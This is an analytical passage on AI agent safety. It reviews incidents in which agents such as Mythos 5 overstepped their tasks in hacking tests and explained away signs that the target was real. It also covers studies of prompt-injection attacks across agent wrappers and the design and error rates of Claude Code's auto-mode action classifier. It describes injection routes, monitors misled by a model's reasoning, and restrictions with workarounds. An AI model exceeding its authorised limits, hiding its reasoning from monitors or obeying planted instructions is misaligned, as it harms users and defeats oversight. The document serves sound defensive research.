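The entry on refusals comes from OpenAI's first public disclosure (OpenAI, 2026), which describes all the models involved as having reduced cyber refusals. The OpenAI case is therefore weak evidence about ordinary refusal training. The Anthropic case is more informative because its models kept their refusals. But every task told the agent to break into something, so the incidents are mainly evidence about whether an agent stays within the limits of its task, and less about whether it would refuse a malicious user.

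Tests by OpenAI and AISI support the idea that pressure to finish a task erodes a model's limits on its own behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, agents traded information on a message board they had improvised in shared software. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved before. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. AISI found that errors in its prompt had led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents also overstepped their limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

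The missing classifiers would probably have helped. Anthropic later tested Fable 5's cyber classifiers on its three main incidents and found they would have blocked all three. OpenAI reports that its production safeguards would have flagged the high-risk responses in ExploitGym as unsafe. In these cases the agents' misconduct happened to be hacking, which these classifiers are built to detect.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

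Anthropic's follow-up also tests the argument about questionnaires unusually directly, because its researchers could ask the model about a situation in which it had already acted.

During the incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. The copies classified 79 percent of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified such signs at only about 1 percent of steps. The model could recognise the evidence when asked about it, but mostly ignored it or explained it away while working on the task.

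The researchers then edited the transcript at a point shortly before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, and let the model continue from there. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. The model took out-of-bounds actions about 45 percent of the time with or without these signs. Someone relying on the model's statements would have expected its behaviour to change much more.

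When Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of cases it looked for a simulated way to do so. A questionnaire would normally state outright that the host was public, so Mythos 5 might well have passed one. It failed when it had to infer this from evidence that stood in the way of finishing the task.

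The model's reports about itself were unreliable too. In answers to follow-up questions, it acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time when asked the ordinary way and 27 percent when promised that its answer would stay private. When it admitted a risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7 percent.

Anthropic had made a related mistake in its July report, which called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. The later assessment finds biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that the company should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said. Such statements can also mislead automated monitors. One monitor missed the Mythos 5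 incident when it read the model's reasoning afterwards, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

This is strong evidence that one model's answers were a poor guide to its actions in one kind of task. Other models were more consistent. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Showing that questionnaires are uninformative in general would require comparing scores with agent behaviour across many models and ordinary tasks.

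Tests in which an agent acts can also be hard to interpret, because the model may recognise that the environment is simulated. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave if they thought the target was real.

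### Why the incidents don't isolate the wrapper

None of these incidents included a comparison of the same model on the same task in different wrappers. The classifiers were off, the task was to attack a system, some tasks may have been impossible, and the runs were long, with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work per run in Anthropic's incidents. Any of these unusual conditions could have contributed to the outcome, and so could the model. In AISI's test, unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is uncertain because the runs weren't independent, as some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

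OpenAI came closest to testing a wrapper with an evaluation it built after the incident. The evaluation measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task, first with the light, generic system prompts OpenAI uses for research models and then with its production wrapper and system prompt. In preliminary experiments, the attack rate with the production setup could drop to less than 1 percent of the rate with the research prompts.

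That would be a very large improvement in safety. But OpenAI changed the wrapper and the prompt together, so either could be responsible. It published no counts, and it identifies the production wrapper as ChatGPT's in one part of its report and Codex's in another. It also didn't test a third-party wrapper. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would need to run the production wrapper with the generic prompt, and the generic set-up with the production prompt. If the prompt caused most of the improvement, a third-party developer could get much of the benefit by writing similar instructions.

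The position of such instructions may matter as much as their content. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from points near the model's harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came last in the prompt, 55 percent when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and 40 percent when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder.

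The model's answers also changed after each summary of the conversation history. Anthropic repeatedly paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might fell to almost zero after the first summary, then jumped to about 40 percent after the second. One transcript isn't enough to establish that the summaries caused these shifts, but a wrapper controls both what a summary keeps and how often the model is reminded of its limits. In a run of several hundred calls, a wrapper that repeats those limits before each risky step might restrain the same model better than one that states them only at the start.

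## Hijacked agents, and the checks that wrappers add themselves

In the July incidents, agents overstepped while pursuing tasks their testers had set. An agent can also do harm through prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. This works because the user's request and the planted text reach the model in the same prompt, and the model may follow either. The user means no harm and may not notice the attack.

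### Why a misuse classifier can let it through

Suppose a shop owner asks OpenClaw to go through her email. One message contains a line telling AI assistants to send the shop's customer list to an outside address. The agent sends the spreadsheet there with a polite two-line note. Nothing in the note resembles malware or dangerous laboratory work, which the strictest provider classifiers are built to detect. The agent might have written the same note if the owner had asked it to send the list to her accountant.

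The email is harmful only because the owner didn't authorise it, and its text doesn't reveal that. A classifier that blocked every email with customer data attached would stop the thief, but it would also keep the list from the accountant. This is another case of displacement. A hijacked agent can still trigger a misuse classifier if the planted text leads it to write something the classifier covers, such as malicious code.

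*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness of filters outside the wrapper, called "context blindness". A filter that checks only the agent's next tool call has no access to the poisoned text that prompted the call. This criticism applies less to Anthropic's classifiers, because they also check the files and search results that the model reads. But even a classifier with the whole prompt has to work out what the user would have approved, which is a different problem from recognising a weapon or an exploit.

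### The same model in different wrappers

Several teams have kept the model fixed and changed the wrapper to measure how much the wrapper affects whether attacks on the agent succeed. They did not measure whether a provider's classifier blocked anything.

For *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 120 test cases set in five kinds of workplace, including a law office and a hospital's administration. In each case they planted adversarial text in a skill file, an email or a web page. The conversations ran up to 64 turns, and the agent did more than 40 turns of ordinary work before it encountered the text. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action. The team ran every case three times and reported the majority outcome.

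The researchers tested five models in OpenClaw, then tested one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two more wrappers. These were Nanobot, a lightweight agent framework, and NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed version of OpenClaw with added controls on file and network access.

| Wrapper, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Skill file | Email | Web page | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
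| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

Changing the wrapper moved the overall rate by at most 8.6 points, while changing the model in OpenClaw moved it by 35 points, from 40.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0 percent for GPT-5.1. Chance could explain the 8.6-point gap, since with 120 cases in each wrapper, a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from −4 to +21 points. The figures for NemoClaw and Nanobot may also count individual runs instead of majority outcomes, because each column should be based on 40 cases and 58.3 percent of 40 isn't a whole number.

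NemoClaw's sandbox didn't help because its network controls had nothing to block. The test intercepted every outgoing action, and an attack could succeed just by getting a false value or a secret into a draft.

A larger difference comes from *SADF* (2026), a public code repository for a "synthetic agent deception framework". *SADF: The Orchestration Framework Is the Attack Surface* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Julie Brunias presented the work at the DEF CON hacking conference in August. *SADF* tests agents with simulated tools against 32 attacks of eight kinds, including poisoned memory and manipulated search results. Sonnet 4.6 faced each attack 20 times in each of four frameworks, or 640 runs per framework. The attacks compromised it in 11.9 percent of runs in CrewAI, 18.1 percent in LangChain, 20.0 percent in AutoGen and 31.1 percent in SmolAgents.

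Without a framework, the rate was 15.6 percent, so CrewAI appears to make the model safer and SmolAgents appears to make it much less safe. But that baseline comes from only 32 runs, and its 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 32 percent includes the rates for all four frameworks. Callahan describes a later version with 5,119 runs across eight set-ups and a baseline of 15.5 percent. Since 5,119 is one less than eight times 640, that version probably tested the model without a framework as often as with each framework. Even so, repeating 32 attacks 20 times gives much weaker evidence than running 640 different attacks.

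The repository also calls for caution because it contains earlier findings that are described there as fabricated and not used in any submission. The current results come with terminal logs, which should make them easier to check, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues) also held the model fixed, testing the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in eight agent designs. Security broke in 29 percent of cases on average with LangGraph and 51 percent with AutoGPT. CrewAI, the safest framework in SADF, was the second worst here at 48 percent. The two projects used different models, tasks and definitions of a break, and Agent-Fence also counted attacks that only ran up the user's bill. A framework's rank in one test is therefore weak evidence of its rank in another.

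### The Concordia study of coding agents

In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) at Concordia University reached almost the opposite conclusion from SADF. They put malicious instructions into issues, the bug reports and requests that developers file on a software project, and gave them to the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. Of the malicious issues, 66.5 percent got past every safeguard. Almost all rejections came from the model rather than the framework.

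Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* describes a test that ran 696 malicious variants of six ordinary GitHub issues in six combinations of agent and model. Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code review, gives the results by agent. Attacks succeeded 41.1 percent of the time in Claude Code and 79.2 percent in Codex Desktop. In Cursor, which can run both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the rate was 41.1 percent with Sonnet 4.6 and 84.8 percent with GPT-5.3 Codex.

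Cursor helps separate the wrapper's effect from the model's. With Sonnet 4.6, it matched Claude Code's figure to the decimal. Hyrax reports an average of 66.5 percent for Cursor. If that covers all three models in the study, the two GPT models must average 79.2 percent, exactly the figure for Codex Desktop. In this comparison, the third-party wrapper was as safe as the provider's own.

### First-party wrappers against OpenClaw

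*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that is more directly relevant to OpenClaw. The researchers wrote 210 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each task pairs a harmless user request with limits on which tools and records the agent may use and what information it may pass on. Hidden logs record every tool call, so an agent that breaks these limits can't earn a good score just by giving a correct answer.

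The adherence score below averages compliance with the limits on tools, records and information, where 1 is perfect. The injection score, also out of 1, measures how well the agent resisted planted text that arrived through a tool.

| Model | Adherence in OpenClaw | Adherence in the provider's wrapper | Injection score in OpenClaw | Injection score in the provider's wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
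| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.53 (Claude Code) | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 (Claude Code) | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 (Codex) | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Both Claude models kept to the limits better in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.4 did much worse in Codex than in OpenClaw. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Codex letting the model take many more actions, which gave it more chances to exceed the limits. GPT-5.4 also completed more of the work in Codex. All three models resisted injection slightly better in their provider's wrapper, but the gains were only 0.03 to 0.06, and scores were poor in every wrapper. GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, also graded the injection results.

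### What could reconcile the studies

Part of the disagreement comes from how people describe the size of an effect. SADF's worst framework had 2.6 times the compromise rate of its best, which sounds decisive. Another measure is the share of the variation between individual runs that the choice of framework explains. For $k$ frameworks tested equally often, with compromise rates $p_j$ and an average of $\bar{p}$, it is

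$$\eta^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j-\bar{p})^2}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

The choice among SADF's four frameworks explains about 3 percent of the variation. The rest comes from other sources, such as chance and which attack the agent faced. By the same formula, the choice among five models explains about 6 percent of the variation in ClawSafety, and the choice among three wrappers about 0.5 percent.

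Gringras's experiment, which involved no injected instructions, also found an effect that was small by one measure but could still matter to users. The wrapper explained only 0.1 to 2.5 percent of the variation in each model's answers, but the share of safe answers on a given test varied between set-ups by an average of 6.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 27.7 points for DeepSeek V3.2.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, argue that developers also affect a coding agent's vulnerability to a poisoned project through the task they delegate, how they phrase it, and which skills or rules they supply. Two studies of the same agent could therefore get different results because their test users asked for different things.

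The most convincing explanation, though, is whether the wrapper's own checks were on. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding wrappers on one model, GLM-5.2, with the checks on and off. When the wrappers approved every action automatically, 86.7 to 100 percent of the attack's effects occurred in every wrapper. When risky actions needed approval, the figure ranged from 0 percent in Qwen Code to 81.7 percent in Codex's command-line version.

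The same reviewer, a separate language model, handled approvals for all six, so much of the difference probably came from which actions each wrapper sent to the reviewer. If a wrapper runs whatever the underlying model requests, that model's judgement is the main defence, as in the Concordia results. Wrappers can differ a great deal when they refuse actions themselves.

### What the checks stop, and what they cost

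HarnessSecurity-Bench also tested eight other checks in 2,500 runs of 23 coding tasks with planted attacks. A program then examined files, databases and network records to determine how much of the attack had worked and how much of the real task the agent had completed.

| Check | Attack effects without it | Attack effects with it | Task requirements met without it | Task requirements met with it |
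|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for risky actions | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
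| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Filter for injected text (one wrapper) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Each check was tested on its own two to four tasks, so the rows can't be ranked. For example, a list of forbidden commands did well against attacks that needed those commands, but an attacker who knew the list would avoid them.

Network isolation is effective because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If the operating system refuses a connection, the connection stays blocked however plausible the planted text was. But legitimate work often needs the same connection. Of the 162 task requirements that agents stopped meeting under isolation, 161 involved network access that the job required.

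Some checks barely interfered with the user's tasks. Forbidding certain commands even improved the work slightly, because some of the attacks damaged files that the user had asked for. Task completion fell from 100 to 80 percent for untrusted projects only because Gemini CLI refused to start in any of them. The other four wrappers in that comparison still completed every task.

Two wrappers may offer a check with the same name but enforce it very differently. Limits on file locations cut the share of attacks that took effect from 100 percent to 0 in Codex's command-line version and from 90 percent to 0 in gptme, a small open-source wrapper. In Claude Code, the share was 97.5 percent with or without the limit. The team found that a restriction often left another route to the same protected action. All of these figures come from a handful of tasks run with GLM-5.2, so they can't reflect checks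 that Anthropic runs on its own servers for Claude.

The filter for injected text reduced successful attack effects the least, from 16 to 14 out of 60. It searches tool output for known attack wording and adds a warning. Most of the planted text in this benchmark read like ordinary project instructions, which such a filter isn't designed to flag.

Lin and colleagues argue that a wrapper should connect its checks so that each can respond to what another finds. Their design labels every piece of text with its source, examines proposed tool calls, limits the agent's privileges and can restore an earlier state after an attack. If it detects repeated trouble, it tightens the other checks. Lin and colleagues tested the design themselves and found that it reduced attack success by about 42 percent compared with an unprotected wrapper, but many attacks still succeeded.

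### Permission prompts and Claude Code's auto mode

The simplest check is to ask the user before each risky action, but this protects only users who read the question. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to measure the problem. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent for people who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Developers might be more careful with their own code than these testers, who worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, but that doesn't explain the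 decline over a session as easily.

Auto mode replaces most of these questions with automatic checks. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, each action goes through several steps:

1. Claude Code lets the agent read files, search, and edit files inside the project without further checks.
2. For other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
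3. If the quick decision is to block, the same classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.
5. When a tool returns a result, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans it for injected instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the result.

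Unlike a misuse classifier, this action classifier assesses whether the user authorised the action and what damage it could do, so it could in principle stop a hijacked agent from sending out the shop's customer list. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. An instruction planted in a web page therefore never reaches the classifier directly, and the agent can't use its explanations to get an action approved.

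Anthropic deliberately withholds some context from the classifier, whereas Lin and colleagues complain about missing context. When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching actions that users hadn't authorised. Without them, though, it sometimes can't tell where a detail came from, such as the identifier of a job that the agent wants to cancel.

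The classifier also checks work that the agent hands to a sub-agent. Inside the sub-agent, the main agent's instruction looks like a request from the user, so an unauthorised step could appear legitimate. Checking at the handoff catches such a step while the user's original request is still available for comparison. A provider's misuse classifier can't make that comparison if it receives only the sub-agent's call.

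### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the original version, which ran on Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Quick decision alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

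The reasoning step removes most false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The examples involved overeager agents, not hijacked ones. Anthropic had already documented overeager behaviour in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but overinterpreted something the user had said earlier.

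Anthropic has improved the classifier since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety testing company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12 percent of them. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, it missed 7 percent. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks in that test, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples.

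In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6 percent. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

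### A clean test and a later success

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it against prompt injection. The testers prepared 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Auto mode accounts for little of that result, because the same models resisted nearly all attacks without its action classifier. With all permission checks bypassed, an average of only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160.

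The wrapper's effect is much easier to measure with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, OpenAI's comparable check, so Auto-review stopped about 69 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, but the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which should, if anything, have put Claude at a disadvantage. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

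None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are much alike. If only the scenarios are treated as independent, the true success rate is below about 4 percent with 95 percent confidence. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would lower that limit to about 0.4 percent. Neither limit applies to an attacker who studies auto mode and designs a new attack for it.

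Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?* reports that on 26 August, twelve days after auto mode became the default, a security researcher's attack on it succeeded in most of a small number of runs. Anthropic closed the researcher's report, saying the feature was working as designed. According to Convective, a consultancy that sells AI services, Anthropic considers auto mode a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and says the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with network access controls.

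Anthropic likewise says in its announcement that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A sandbox limits which files and hosts a command can reach, even if the classifier wrongly predicts what the command will do. But it can't protect a file that the agent needs for its work, or stop a harmful email sent through a mail account that the user has connected.

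### Which defences come with the API

Claude's resistance to injection is trained into its weights, so a third-party wrapper that calls Claude gets it too. How well it works depends on the model and the attack. In OpenClaw, 40 percent of the ClawSafety attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, while nearly all the attacks in the commissioned test failed against its successors. The two tests used different attacks and wrappers, so comparing their results may overstate the improvement from one model generation to the next.

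The action classifier comes with Anthropic's products rather than with access to the model. Claude Code users can use it through auto mode whether they reach the model through the API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. In OpenClaw, no action classifier reviews commands before they run unless the developers or users add a comparable check. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, which widens the difference between its own products and bare API access.

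Anthropic describes the probe that scans tool results as running on the server side, where it could in principle check any wrapper's traffic. But both descriptions present it as part of auto mode, and neither states that it covers requests from other companies' wrappers, so a developer who builds on the API can't assume it will scan their tool results.

Anthropic and OpenAI build further safeguards into their own Chrome extensions. Trajectory Labs left these safeguards out by giving both companies' agents the same plain browser connection. A third-party wrapper with its own browser tool would presumably lack them too.

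A third-party wrapper can therefore give a user less protection against prompt injection than the provider's own product, even though the misuse classifiers on the API are the same. The difference comes from checks that the provider built separately and the wrapper leaves out, not from weaker classifiers. The wrapper's developers can build their own checks.

### When a wrapper makes an agent safer

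A model with no wrapper can't send an email or delete a file, so in that sense any wrapper with tools adds danger. The more useful comparison is with the same model and tools but no checks. An attack then succeeds only if the model follows the planted instructions and the wrapper fails to stop the resulting action:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model follows}) \times P(\text{check misses} \mid \text{model follows})$$

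With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, this is 0.19 × 0.31, or about 0.06. The same check would prevent more successful attacks on a model that usually follows planted instructions, and far fewer on one that almost never does. A wrapper's checks therefore matter most for people who connect the wrapper to a cheaper or older model, as OpenClaw allows.

A wrapper's checks also have to be turned on to work. HarnessSecurity-Bench examined 40 coding wrappers for ten security mechanisms, one of which was auto-approval, a setting that removes protection. It confirmed 205 instances of these mechanisms, 109 of which were off until the user enabled them. It could confirm a filter for injected text in only four wrappers. For the closed-source products, public documentation left more than half of the questions unanswered, so a buyer often can't find out what protection a wrapper has.

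Who made a wrapper is a poor guide to how well it keeps an agent within its limits. Claude Code restrained Claude better than OpenClaw did, but with GPT-5.4, Codex did worse than OpenClaw. gptme enforced its limits on file locations, while Claude Code's had no effect. A developer choosing a wrapper would learn more by testing whether it still blocks a forbidden action when the agent tries to get the same result another way.

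All the rates in these studies are also per attack, while a user's risk depends on how many attacks the agent encounters. Suppose one wrapper lets through 0.5 percent of attacks and a better one 0.2 percent. If the agent in the first wrapper encounters 100 independent attacks in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or 39 percent. If the agent in the better wrapper reads every incoming email and browses freely, and so encounters 1,000 attacks, the chance is 86 percent. Restricting whose messages an agent reads can therefore protect its user more than a better classifier.
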